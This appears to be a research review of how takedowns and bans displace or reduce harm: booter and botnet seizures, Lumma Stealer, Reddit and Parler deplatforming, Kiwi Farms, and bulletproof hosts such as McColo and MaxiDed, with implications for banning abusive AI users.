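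A global total can hide displacement. After the seizure of Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably in revenge, because the Dutch police had led the operation. From March 2019, reflected attacks levelled off while the booters' own attack totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching from reflectors to botnets that attack victims directly. Counting only reflected attacks would have made this change of method look like a lasting success.

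### Warning adverts and decoy sites

Customers of a closed booter still want attacks, so police have also tried to reduce demand and to make customers distrust the next seller they find.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts telling young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on UK and US targets, using an index set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the UK slope fell to about zero, while the US slope rose to 6.8.

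This comparison is more convincing than most of the takedown estimates because the US is a control. English-speaking customers in both countries use many of the same booters and forums, but only people in the UK saw the adverts. However, the comparison covers only one campaign in one country. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly kept newcomers out. Someone who has never used a booter has no regular seller to replace, so deterring newcomers should cause less displacement than shutting down booters that people already use.

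According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but their benefit disappeared soon after the campaign ended. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term results. An AI company could show comparable warnings to people who ask for help with fraud or fake nudes, although the people it most needs to deter may already know that what they're doing is illegal.

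Before the 2022 seizures, the NCA set up fake booters, expecting customers of the seized sites to look for a replacement. People who registered saw a warning instead of an attack menu, and officers visited a few of them. The decoys drew about 7,000 visits in two months. On the busiest day, 30 December, they received 1,234 visits, about a third as many as all the sites seized in the first wave and their replacements. The decoys were mostly inactive after about a week.

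The police revealed the decoy scheme in March 2023, and forum users warned one another about fake sites. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums than in an assessment five years earlier, and much less belief that booters are legal. They don't attribute this to the decoys alone, since there had also been arrests, seizures and adverts in between. The recovery in attacks shows that distrust did not keep enough customers away.

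Police had used a similar trap against drug markets in 2017. After they closed AlphaBay, a large dark-web market, many users moved to a rival called Hansa without knowing that Dutch police were running it. The displacement therefore helped police gather information on the users who moved. The NCA's decoys were instead meant to educate users and weaken their trust in the market. Vu and colleagues point out that such operations raise legal and ethical questions, including possible entrapment.

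Closing markets without a trap seems to have had less lasting effect. Collier and colleagues cite research finding that Operation Onymous, an earlier police action against dark-web drug markets, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no observable long-term effect on the trade.

### Botnets

Police or companies can take down a botnet by seizing the servers that send instructions to infected computers, or by redirecting the computers to servers they control. In some cases they can also remove the malware. Rebuilding the botnet then usually takes longer than registering a new domain for a booter.

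| Botnet or malware network | Takedown | First return of activity |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020, by Microsoft with a court order and separately by US Cyber Command | Never fully stopped |
| Emotet | January 2021, by police in several countries | November 2021, after about ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023, in an operation led by the FBI | December 2023, after less than four months |
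| DanaBot | May 2025, as part of Operation Endgame | November 2025, after about six months |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025, by Microsoft and police in several countries | June 2025, within weeks |

These dates mark the first new activity that outsiders noticed, which can be very small. The FBI had removed Qakbot from about 700,000 computers, and its return in December 2023 was a small e-mail campaign. The dates are also weak evidence of what the people behind the malware were doing, since they may have kept working under another name.

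After Emotet's operators lost their network, they depended on another botnet, TrickBot, to rebuild it. Computers infected with TrickBot, which had survived its own takedown a year earlier, began installing a new version of Emotet. Closing one service therefore achieves less when its operators have partners who can help them rebuild.

When US prosecutors charged Qakbot's alleged leader in 2025, they said that he and his associates had continued to attack companies after the takedown, flooding employees with e-mail and then posing as technical support to get access. If that is right, tracking only the Qakbot malware would have suggested that the takedown was a near-complete success, even though the same people were still extorting victims by other means.

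Operation Endgame, which European and US authorities began in 2024, tries to address this problem by targeting several malware networks and their suppliers together. Its targets in May 2025 included DanaBot, which began as a tool for stealing bank details. Security MEA's *ClickFix Attacks Surge More Than 500%* (2025) reports that DanaBot's activity before the takedown was 52% higher than in the previous half-year. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) describes its return by November, with new control servers hidden in the Tor anonymity network. The six-month interruption was much longer than any found in the booter studies, but a report of renewed activity doesn't show how many victims DanaBot regained or what its customers used in the meantime.

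Removing the control servers can also leave the infected machines vulnerable. Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers still carried the Conficker malware years after defenders took over its control channels. Many routers also remained compromised two years after the disruption of the VPNFilter network.

### Lumma Stealer after May 2025

The takedown of Lumma Stealer is the most thoroughly documented recent takedown of this kind. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other private data from infected computers, and its makers rent it to other criminals. It was the most widespread infostealer of 2024, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). SecurityWeek reported that it infected nearly 400,000 Windows computers in the two months before the takedown.

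In May 2025, Microsoft and police in several countries seized or blocked about 2,300 of Lumma's domains and took over the panel that customers used to manage their thefts. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes the modest aims of slowing the attackers, making their campaigns less effective and cutting their income.

Lumma's operators soon rebuilt. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports that the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to usual levels in June and July. Lumma's main developer wrote on a crime forum that the authorities had wiped the group's server and its backups but could not seize the machine because it was in a country beyond their reach. The group then relied less on the US company Cloudflare to hide its servers and more on Russian hosting companies. This displacement between providers probably made another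 takedown harder.

Another security company's data differ on the scale of the recovery. ESET (2025) counted 86% fewer Lumma detections from June to November than in the previous six months. The longer version of the report (ESET, 2025) gives totals of more than 60,000 before and fewer than 9,000 afterwards, but it also describes detections as returning soon after June to levels similar to those before the takedown. One month at the earlier average would have produced about 10,000 detections, more than ESET counted from June to November. Any full recovery in ESET's data must therefore have been very brief, or the comparison must be with an unusually quiet period before the takedown.

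Lumma was disrupted again in September, when someone published what were said to be the names, addresses and bank details of several of its operators. The operators also said that their Telegram accounts had been stolen. The number of active control domains fell sharply on 17 September but was back to its earlier level by 7 October. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* (2025) says that many customers moved in the meantime to rival infostealers such as Vidar and StealC, and that Lumma's activity rose again from the week of 20 October.

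Exposing the alleged operators may have hurt Lumma's business more than losing 2,300 domains did, because customers of a criminal service worry that they will be identified too. But the exposure came only four months after the takedown, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. ESET could not verify that the published details were genuine.

Reports from 2026 differ on how much of Lumma is left. Paganini (2026), in *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*, relays findings by the security company Bitdefender that Lumma had rebounded by February. In May, it was still one of the three most prevalent infostealers in the collection that SecuriTricks' *May 2026 Infostealer Trend Report* (2026) summarises. However, ESET (2026) does not list Lumma among the ten most detected infostealers for the first half of the year. Each company's data comes from its own customers or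 samples, so Lumma could be common in one dataset and rare in another.

Lumma's brand therefore survived in a weakened form, its operators rebuilt at least twice, and some of its customers went on stealing with other tools. These facts don't show whether total harm fell. ESET detected 26% fewer infostealers of all kinds in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, which might suggest that rivals did not fully replace Lumma. But ESET's detections of all threats fell by 13% over the same period, so part of the decline probably wasn't specific to infostealers. Detections also don't measure how many passwords criminals stole, or how much money they took using those passwords.

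## Tracking banned users and communities to their next platform

Worldwide counts of attacks and infections rarely show where the customers of a closed service went. Social media users are easier to track because many keep the same username when they move. When Reddit bans a subreddit, one of its thousands of user-run forums, researchers can search for the members' usernames on other sites and compare their posts from before and after the ban.

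### How researchers follow users

A typical study collects posts from a community for some months before a ban and, for a similar period afterwards, from the site its members moved to. Researchers compare activity (posts and active users), newcomers (usernames not seen before) and toxicity (how hostile the posts are, as scored by software trained on human ratings). *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation actions, includes such records for communities that moved from Reddit to Voat, a minimally moderated Reddit clone that closed in 2020.

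Matching individual users across platforms helps explain a change in average behavior. Suppose members of the new site post twice as often as members of the old one did. The move may have made people more active, or perhaps only the most active people moved. Researchers can tell which by comparing each matched user's posting rate before and after the move.

Researchers who track banned users across platforms overcount both departures and newcomers, because someone who changes username looks like one person who quit and another who joined. They also can't see private channels or people who read without posting. And they measure speech rather than harm, so a toxicity score misses a threatening phone call and may count a hostile post that hurt nobody.

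### Two communities that built their own websites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two large communities from Reddit to websites that their leaders had set up. The first, r/The_Donald, was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump and moved in February 2020 after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. The second, r/Incels, was a forum for men who called themselves involuntary celibates, and Reddit banned it in November 2017.

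The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They left out the 15 days on either side of the move because activity was erratic then. They fitted a straight line to the remaining data on each side and measured the jump between the two lines. The first three rows of the table show their model's estimates of the levels just before and just after the move. The last two rows show totals for the full 120 days.

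| Measure | r/The_Donald, before and after | r/Incels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers a day | 215 to 137 | 225 to 10 |
| Active users a day | 7,600 to 2,800 | 960 to 180 |
| Posts a day | 26,700 to 12,200 | 4,800 to 2,200 |
| Users over 120 days | 80,000 to 38,500 | 18,100 to 2,300 |
| Posts over 120 days | 2.95 million to 2.67 million | 358,000 to 411,000 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the bans significantly reduced activity and recruitment. The number of users clearly fell, but how much posting changed depends on the period measured. Posting roughly halved at the time of the move and then recovered. Over the full 120 days, the first community produced only 10% fewer posts than before, and the second produced 15% more. The archive of Reddit posts had problems on a few days, which may slightly exaggerate the recovery. On the Trump site, much of the increase came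 after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which set off weeks of protest and political argument. r/Incels had been growing quickly before its ban, so it might have produced far more posts if Reddit had not banned it.

Far fewer people were therefore writing almost as many posts, mainly because the most active members moved. The researchers matched 8,651 users from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels to accounts on the new platforms. On Reddit, the matched r/The_Donald users had averaged 127 posts each in 120 days, compared with 37 for all members. After the move, a typical matched user from r/The_Donald posted about 43% less, and one from r/Incels about 31% less.

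After the move, the share of toxic posts among matched users from r/The_Donald rose by about 32%, and they used "we" and "they" more, which the researchers treat as signs of radicalisation. The researchers connect the increase in toxicity to the loss of Reddit's moderation, since members could now post things that Reddit would probably have removed. Among users from r/Incels, toxicity did not change significantly.

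### Who leaves and who stays

Most members of a banned community don't leave the platform. In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied 16,828 people who had posted regularly in the 15 most popular of these, comparing their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. It found that 15.6% stopped commenting altogether. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) found that the share was about 20% after an earlier round of bans in 2015.

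In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. Their toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than 70% of the median score before the ban (0.137).

Cima and colleagues attribute these increases to resentment, and point out that nearly all the very large changes were upwards. But a score can't fall below zero, so a user who starts at 0.137 can rise by 0.25 but can't fall by that much. There was also no comparison group, and some people's scores would have risen over those months without a ban, so the 5% is better read as an upper limit on how many people the ban made much worse. The researchers also didn't follow the 15.6% to other sites, so the improvement on Reddit doesn't show that the most toxic users had stopped.

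*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examines which members of two banned subreddits moved to a new site. The subreddits were r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate, which was devoted to abusing overweight people and was banned in 2015. Members were more likely to post on the new site if they had been more toxic, had written more emotionally, or had posted in only a few other subreddits. In r/The_Donald, a 20% higher toxicity score was associated with an 8% higher probability of moving. Ties to other members did not predict who moved, but they did predict who stayed active on both sites. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people active on both sites became more toxic on Reddit.

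Whole communities also respond differently to bans. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate with GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in 2018. Users of both generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but the QAnon group held together better and was more likely to rebuild its old social connections. Voat had several QAnon forums by 2018, whereas it had been a very small site when the r/fatpeoplehate users arrived. The QAnon group's resilience may therefore be due as much to having existing forums to join as to stronger belief.

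### What happened on Voat

Two recent studies examine activity on the platform that receives banned users. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the matching Voat forums for 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. The count rose from 180 to 46,750 in the forum for r/fatpeoplehate and from 3,727 to 36,051 in the one for GreatAwakening. These totals include activity by people who had never used the banned subreddits, because Ahmed did not match users across the two sites.

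The study's main lesson is that talk of moving between platforms is hard to measure. In the r/fatpeoplehate forum, the share of posts that discussed moving fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, although the number of such posts must have risen from about 7 to about 260. Anyone who tracked only the share would have concluded that interest in moving had collapsed during an influx. Only about a fifth of the posts that keyword searches flagged as talk of moving were genuine, and the searches missed 87% of the genuine ones. Researchers who search crime forums for posts by banned AI users face the same problem.

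In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to people who were already on Voat for other reasons. They followed six forums on harmless subjects, such as games, technology and funny pictures, through four waves of Reddit bans from 2015 to 2020. Toxicity in these forums doubled. Few newcomers became central figures, and in most months fewer than 5% of them were as well connected as the top tenth of existing users. The newcomers changed the forums through their numbers, making up 60 to 80% of active users in most periods.

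Members of loosely organised communities spread out into these general forums, while close-knit groups mostly kept to their own. A ban can therefore harm bystanders at the destination, and studying only the banned users would not reveal this. However, Tomašević and colleagues counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, including people who had found Voat independently, so the bans may not explain the whole increase. Most of the first arrivals soon left. Active users in the six forums peaked at 11,267 in July 2015 and later settled between 2,000 and 3,000.

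### Banned influencers and the Parler shutdown

Much of the harm from a public figure depends on how many people pay attention, which members' posts alone don't show. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, such as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. The study measured attention through Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages, which reflect interest in a person wherever that person now posts. It compared the banned influencers with others whom the platforms had not yet banned but later did.

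Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, it was 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than it would have been without the ban. The scandal that leads to a ban usually attracts attention too, so the researchers argue that the ban itself probably reduced attention by more than this. They found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and suggest that platforms consider temporary ones. The data are too imprecise to support that advice. On Google, the uncertainty range for the difference runs from 45% lower to 135% higher, so one kind of ban could still be much more effective than the other.

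The shutdown of Parler had a very different result. Parler, a social network popular with the far right, had about 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it returned with another host on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company record their browsing. These data avoid two of the usual gaps, because they include people who read without posting and they show visits to ten other fringe services, including Telegram, without matching usernames.

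The researchers compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites but had spent little or no time on Parler. They calculated how much each group's chance of visiting a site on a given day changed after the shutdown, then took the difference between the two changes.

| Change in the chance of a daily visit | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
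| Other fringe sites | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe sites together | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

The increase elsewhere roughly cancelled the loss on Parler. This is the clearest case of near-complete displacement among the social media studies, and the only one here that follows individuals across a set of substitutes. But it covers only six weeks of unusual political tension, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest fall in total use. A daily visit also counts the same regardless of its length.

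In the influencer study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest how both results can be true. On a large platform, many people come across a figure like Jones without looking for him, and a ban ends those chance encounters. People who had installed Parler had already sought out that kind of content, so they looked for it again elsewhere. If this is right, an audience follows only to the extent that it was already looking for the content.

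Others may also take a banned person's place. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that after Twitter removed accounts, including Trump's, right-wing influencers and commentators accounted for a larger share of the content studied, and commentators' tweets spread 88% further. Matching usernames or measuring attention to the banned person would not detect this replacement, which occurred within a single platform.

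There is also some evidence of deterrence. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) used data from 762 survey respondents. Their posting on Twitter had been increasing before the mass bans of January 2021, and the increase stopped afterwards. The change was sharper among people with more extreme views. But interest in politics often falls after an election, which could explain part of the change.

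### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms was the largest and longest-running forum devoted to harassment. Its members stalked feminists, transgender people and disabled people, among others, and published their private details. Some of the people they harassed killed themselves. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes what was probably the most extensive attempt by technology companies to close such a site.

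Earlier attempts by companies to cut off the forum had not visibly reduced its activity. Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Google's advertising service all dropped it in 2016, and hundreds of server-rental firms refused it between 2014 and 2019. The company that registered its domain dropped it in 2021 but allowed 14 days to find a replacement, and the forum found one.

In August 2022, a forum member sent police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist with a false report of murder. The activist then campaigned on Twitter for companies to stop serving the forum. The most important was Cloudflare, which protected it from attacks that flood a site with traffic. Cloudflare first refused, arguing that it should not police content without a court order. Within days it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to life, and other companies did the same.

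| Date in 2022 | Who acted | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 August | Internet providers discarded its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare ended its protection | Activity fell by about 20%, and the forum continued at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian rival of Cloudflare, did the same | The Russian address went down |
| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection firm, and the provider of another address withdrew | Every address was down by 18 September |
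| 27 September | | Back online |
| 23 October | Zayo, one of about 15 top-level network operators, blocked it | Offline for a week |
| 30 October | | Back online, with only brief trouble until the end of the year |

Cloudflare's action first brought the forum publicity. The next day, visits to the forum's addresses doubled and searches for its name rose sevenfold. As each address failed, visitors tried the next, and discussion moved to the forum's Telegram channels. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. When the forum returned, users went back to it and the Telegram channels gradually became quieter. The closest rival forum gained no significant activity, so nearly all the displaced activity went to other channels run by the same people.

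By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic were all about half their earlier level. Vu and colleagues report that 87% of casual users and about half of the core members left. These percentages include everyone who had posted since 2013, many of whom must have lost interest years before, so the campaign did not drive away 87% of the people using the forum at the time. The remaining core members posted almost as often as before, about three times a day instead of 3.5. Another 1,488 people joined. In the first two weeks, their posts were 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as before, and they gradually became more like the older members.

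Vu and colleagues give several reasons for the recovery. The owner fully controlled the forum's data and could restore it anywhere. He was technically skilled, and he built his own protection against attacks and eventually his own hosting company. Nobody arrested or otherwise stopped him, and he had publicly condemned the most obvious crimes, which made prosecution harder. His opponents also lost interest. The campaign peaked at nearly 900 tweets on 25 August and had fallen below 100 a day a few weeks later, and the activist declared the forum dead before it came back.

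The halving did not last either. Despite further attacks and interruptions in 2023, the forum's activity at one point returned to its level before the campaign. The forum then moved mainly to the dark web between May and July, and an attempt to return to the ordinary internet in late July was unstable. Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders against one company after another would work better, because each order could take months, while the companies had needed only hours or days. They had no data on offline harassment, so nobody knows whether the forum's victims were safer while it was down.

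### A smaller audience and a more committed core

Banning a community tends to reduce how many people see or join it more reliably than it curbs the behaviour of its most committed members. Reach fell in nearly all of these cases, with Parler the main exception. The evidence that the remaining members become more extreme is weaker, appearing in r/The_Donald but not clearly in r/Incels. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) cites a study in which users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on the fringe site Gab. But according to Cima and colleagues, Mekacher and colleagues' own research on people who moved from Twitter to Gettr found that polarised users were less toxic there because they met fewer opponents.

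Whether fewer but more toxic posts are an improvement depends on who does the harm. In the Reddit study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether it would be good to halve the number of posts if each user became 10% more toxic. If harm is proportional to the number of toxic posts, this would clearly be an improvement, because s × q in the harm formula would be 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. But if a few organisers do most of the harm, losing the onlookers may change little. On Kiwi Farms, 9% of users had written about 80% of the posts, so losing every casual user would have removed only about a fifth of the posts.

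Reach matters more over longer periods. Every community loses members as they get bored or busy, and one that attracts 10 newcomers a day instead of 225 will have trouble replacing them. A 120-day study is too short to capture this decline. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that platforms should ban harmful communities early, before they have enough committed members to start their own website.

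### What a banned AI user can do without

Most members of banned subreddits did not move to another site, and most people who misuse a chatbot on impulse probably would not switch to another provider either. The closure of sexual deepfake sites is the nearest direct test of this. But if AI misuse is as concentrated among a few users as posting on Kiwi Farms, a company could lose most of its abusive users and still prevent only a small part of the abuse.

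People banned from an AI service mostly don't lose an audience. A forum is worth little until other members arrive, so everyone who moves depends on others moving too, but the romance fraud group can switch chatbots without persuading anyone to follow. It finds victims on dating sites, and a ban from a model company doesn't affect its accounts there. It has no public following to lose and doesn't depend on a stream of newcomers. Falls in attention of 43 or 63% are therefore a poor guide to what an AI ban would do to such a group. The Parler users and the core members of Kiwi Farms are a closer comparison, because they knew what they wanted and looked for it elsewhere.

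Some AI misuse does need an audience. A covert influence campaign fails if nobody reads it, but its readers are on social media, so a social platform can cut the campaign off from them and a model company can't. Sellers of relay access also need their customers to be able to find them again, as the booters did.

The rise in toxicity is only partly relevant to AI shutdowns. A fraud group is unlikely to become angrier because it lost an account. But r/The_Donald also moved from a site with outside moderators to one without them, and a group that switches from a hosted chatbot to a downloaded model makes a similar change. It may then do things the chatbot had blocked.

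Rebuilding is also easier for the fraud group than it was for Kiwi Farms. The forum's owner had to keep a public address working for thousands of visitors while attackers and network operators tried to take it down. A group that runs a model for six people needs no public address, and its opponents may not know that its server exists. It mainly needs a bulletproof or careless hosting company that won't shut it down.

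## Case records of bulletproof hosting

A bulletproof host sells servers that stay online despite complaints, which the owner of Kiwi Farms had to build for himself. Its customers run botnets, phishing pages, drug shops and other services that an ordinary hosting company would remove. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) found that prices rise with the risk. A typical virtual server for pirated material or dubious investment schemes cost about $10 a month, while hosting for malware, phishing or botnets cost $30 to $800.

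The first bulletproof hosts, such as the Russian Business Network in the mid-2000s, kept their own servers in countries with weak computer-crime laws, according to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*. This gave them some protection from the police, but it put all of a host's criminal customers in one recognisable range of internet addresses, which other companies could block. Each host also depended on a few larger networks for its connection to the rest of the internet, and any of them could cut it off.

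### McColo's disconnection in 2008

McColo was a hosting company in California that housed the control servers of about six major botnets. The Washington Post showed evidence against McColo to the two companies that connected it to the internet (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Both companies disconnected it on 11 November 2008. Infected computers around the world lost contact with these servers and stopped sending spam.

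Estimates of the immediate fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts it at about 60% of all attempts to deliver spam. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of spam sources, thinks the low estimates came from mail systems that counted only the spam that got past such lists, which had already stopped most botnet spam. Clayton found large differences between filters at a British internet provider. One filter had rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day because the recipient did not exist, but rejected only about 50,000 a day afterwards.

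Spam began to rise again within two weeks. It took four months to return to its old level, according to Google figures reported in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If spam fell by 60% and then recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about 10% of a year's spam. That is more than any of the booter interventions achieved on a similar estimate, although filters would have stopped many of the spam messages anyway.

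Spam recovered unevenly across networks. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) studied Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, whose infected computers could be identified by their unusual network settings. Spam was almost back to normal at a research network by April 2009, but still about half its earlier peak at a company in Tokyo.

Mori and colleagues suggest that spammers moved from Srizbi to other botnets. Part of their evidence is that the share of the Tokyo company's spam coming from ordinary Windows computers rose. But their monthly counts for that company show little sign that spam from other botnets replaced Srizbi's.

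| Spam received by the Tokyo company | From Srizbi | From all other sources |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 11.3 million | 13.7 million |
| January 2009 | 0.6 million | 10.3 million |
| March 2009 | 0.2 million | 13.3 million |

Other sources sent no more mail in March 2009 than in the June before the disconnection. Their share rose mainly because Srizbi's messages were gone from the total. However, their volume was growing quickly, and one company's mail is not enough to establish what happened worldwide.

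McColo tried to return on 15 November, when a reseller connected it to another large network, Telia. Its botnets sent spam for a few hours until Telia cancelled the connection. The botnets' operators then looked for other hosts. Srizbi's software regularly generated new domain names where infected computers would look for instructions, so its operators could regain control by registering one of those names and finding a server. According to The Register (2008), researchers at the security company FireEye kept registering the domains first until they could no longer afford to.

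Srizbi's operators then set up most of their new control servers in Estonia. About 100,000 infected computers could reach these servers for some 13 hours before the servers went offline. Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* identifies the host as Starline Web Services, a very small company. One server in Frankfurt remained. The older version of Srizbi never came back, and a newer version spread less widely.

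Other botnets recovered more successfully. eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* reported that Asprox and Rustock had new control servers within two weeks. Mega-D's operators took about three weeks to rebuild theirs, according to Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown*. Cutwail lost little in the disconnection and soon increased its output. Sophos thought Cutwail had probably picked up customers from other botnets, which would be displacement between criminal suppliers as well as between hosts.

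McColo had probably benefited when Atrivo, a US host, went offline shortly before it did. According to Spamhaus, many of McColo's control servers had originally been at Atrivo. Spamhaus also warned that botnet operators would spread more malware to replace the computers they had lost, and said that disconnecting McColo had probably set back police investigations of its customers.

The large fall in spam depended on how many botnets relied on one host. When another host, 3FN, went offline in June 2009, Spamhaus could barely see the effect in total spam, because only one botnet family had collapsed. By 9 June, one version of that botnet had recovered to about a quarter of its former volume, apparently through control servers at other providers.

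### Resale on lawful networks

Bulletproof hosts have since become harder to disconnect because many no longer run their own network. They rent servers from lawful companies and resell them to criminals. Many such companies offer discounts to resellers and leave them to deal with complaints. Alrwais and colleagues applied to two of these companies under a false name to test how carefully they checked new resellers. One verified a phone number by text message, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had servers from both, for $79 and $215 a month.

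Resale made blocking whole networks much less useful. Alrwais and colleagues trained software to find suspicious blocks of addresses that larger networks had assigned to customers. It flagged 785 blocks at the American telecommunications company AT&T, only 0.06% of the company's total. Refusing all AT&T traffic would therefore have cut off more than a thousand other blocks for each suspicious one. Even at the network with the most flagged blocks, about half of the network's blocks were not flagged.

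Blocking individual addresses avoids most of this damage, but the host can give the customer a new address. Alrwais and colleagues bought several servers from bulletproof hosts, and in three cases the host moved them after their addresses appeared on blocklists. The websites the researchers saw moving used an average of three address blocks and survived for an average of 6.7 months.

The researchers proposed blocking a customer's whole address block, rather than a single address or an entire network. Between December 2015 and August 2016, their software flagged 39,000 address blocks on 3,200 networks. Some may have belonged to careless or hacked customers rather than criminals. The software found only a third of the blocks on which the researchers themselves had bought bulletproof hosting. On average, it needed about 130 days of activity to recognise a block, while blocks that networks withdrew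 had lasted about 120 days, so many hosts could have moved before the software flagged them.

Investigators also face chains of shell companies that, according to Intel 471's *Bulletproof Hosting*, give false registration details and don't respond to complaints. Closing one company may leave the servers running under another.

### What MaxiDed's records show

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, one of the larger bulletproof hosts, and arrested two men who allegedly owned and administered it. The police recovered its database, which covered more than seven years. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) used the database to study the business. The records are probably reliable, because they matched data from a police wiretap that had run for over two years.

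MaxiDed was mostly a marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers from lawful hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse they would allow. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Customers did not know that the merchants existed, and the lawful hosting companies may not have known about MaxiDed.

Merchants charged little extra to allow abuse. The median virtual server cost $35 a month if the merchant allowed abuse and $25 if not, and the median dedicated server cost $146 and $95 respectively. Only servers for the riskiest uses, such as sending traffic with forged addresses, cost much more. Their median price was 3.5 times that of servers on which merchants allowed no abuse. Supply also far exceeded demand, since only about a fifth of the nearly 15,000 offers that allowed abuse ever sold.

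MaxiDed promised little protection for these prices. If a lawful hosting company cut off a server early, the customer lost the remaining rent. This happened to 15% to 23% of the servers that allowed abuse, depending on the kind of abuse. Customers with the riskiest uses limited their losses by renting for about a month at a time, and the median loss was six days' rent, which to them was a small business expense. MaxiDed also sold help with recovery, and charged one customer a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on.

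Noroozian and colleagues looked for parts of the business that outsiders could have cut off.

| Part of the business | What the records show | How MaxiDed could get around a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful hosting companies | 394 supplied servers, and 15 of them hosted half of those sold for abuse | Merchants could turn to hundreds of others |
| Merchants | Two listed 89% of the offers that allowed abuse | It could recruit others, though replacing these two would have been hard |
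| Payment services | WebMoney and Bitcoin brought in 83% of revenue | It accepted more cryptocurrencies as PayPal became harder to use |
| The marketplace | One business handled customers and payments | None, once police had seized the servers and arrested the operators |

The two leading merchants would have been good targets, but outsiders could hardly have identified them. Public records listed a reseller or other customer for only 24% of the addresses sampled at 22 reputable hosting companies, and MaxiDed never appeared in them. The method that Alrwais and colleagues had proposed two years earlier depends on such records, so it would have missed most of these servers.

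That left two options, closing the marketplace or raising its costs. Noroozian and colleagues think higher costs might have worked because profits were so low. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over its lifetime and kept about $280,000 before paying staff. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. They suggest that even a credible threat of prosecution could have raised costs by forcing MaxiDed, which advertised openly, to work more secretly.

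However, the same operators ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things. DepFile earned them about $4.4 million in profit from 2013 to 2018 and left about $400,000 of its MaxiDed bills unpaid. They could have used that income to keep MaxiDed open at a loss, so a modest rise in hosting costs might have had little effect. Raising costs is more likely to be effective against a host that has to support itself.

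MaxiDed's records are strong evidence of what criminals paid and which suppliers they relied on. But the records end with the seizure, so they don't show how many of the 6,782 paying customers moved to another host, or whether those customers' victims suffered less. Noroozian and colleagues expected the merchants to survive, since they could list the same servers on another marketplace. MaxiDed may not be typical, because hosts that advertise less openly are harder for police to find.

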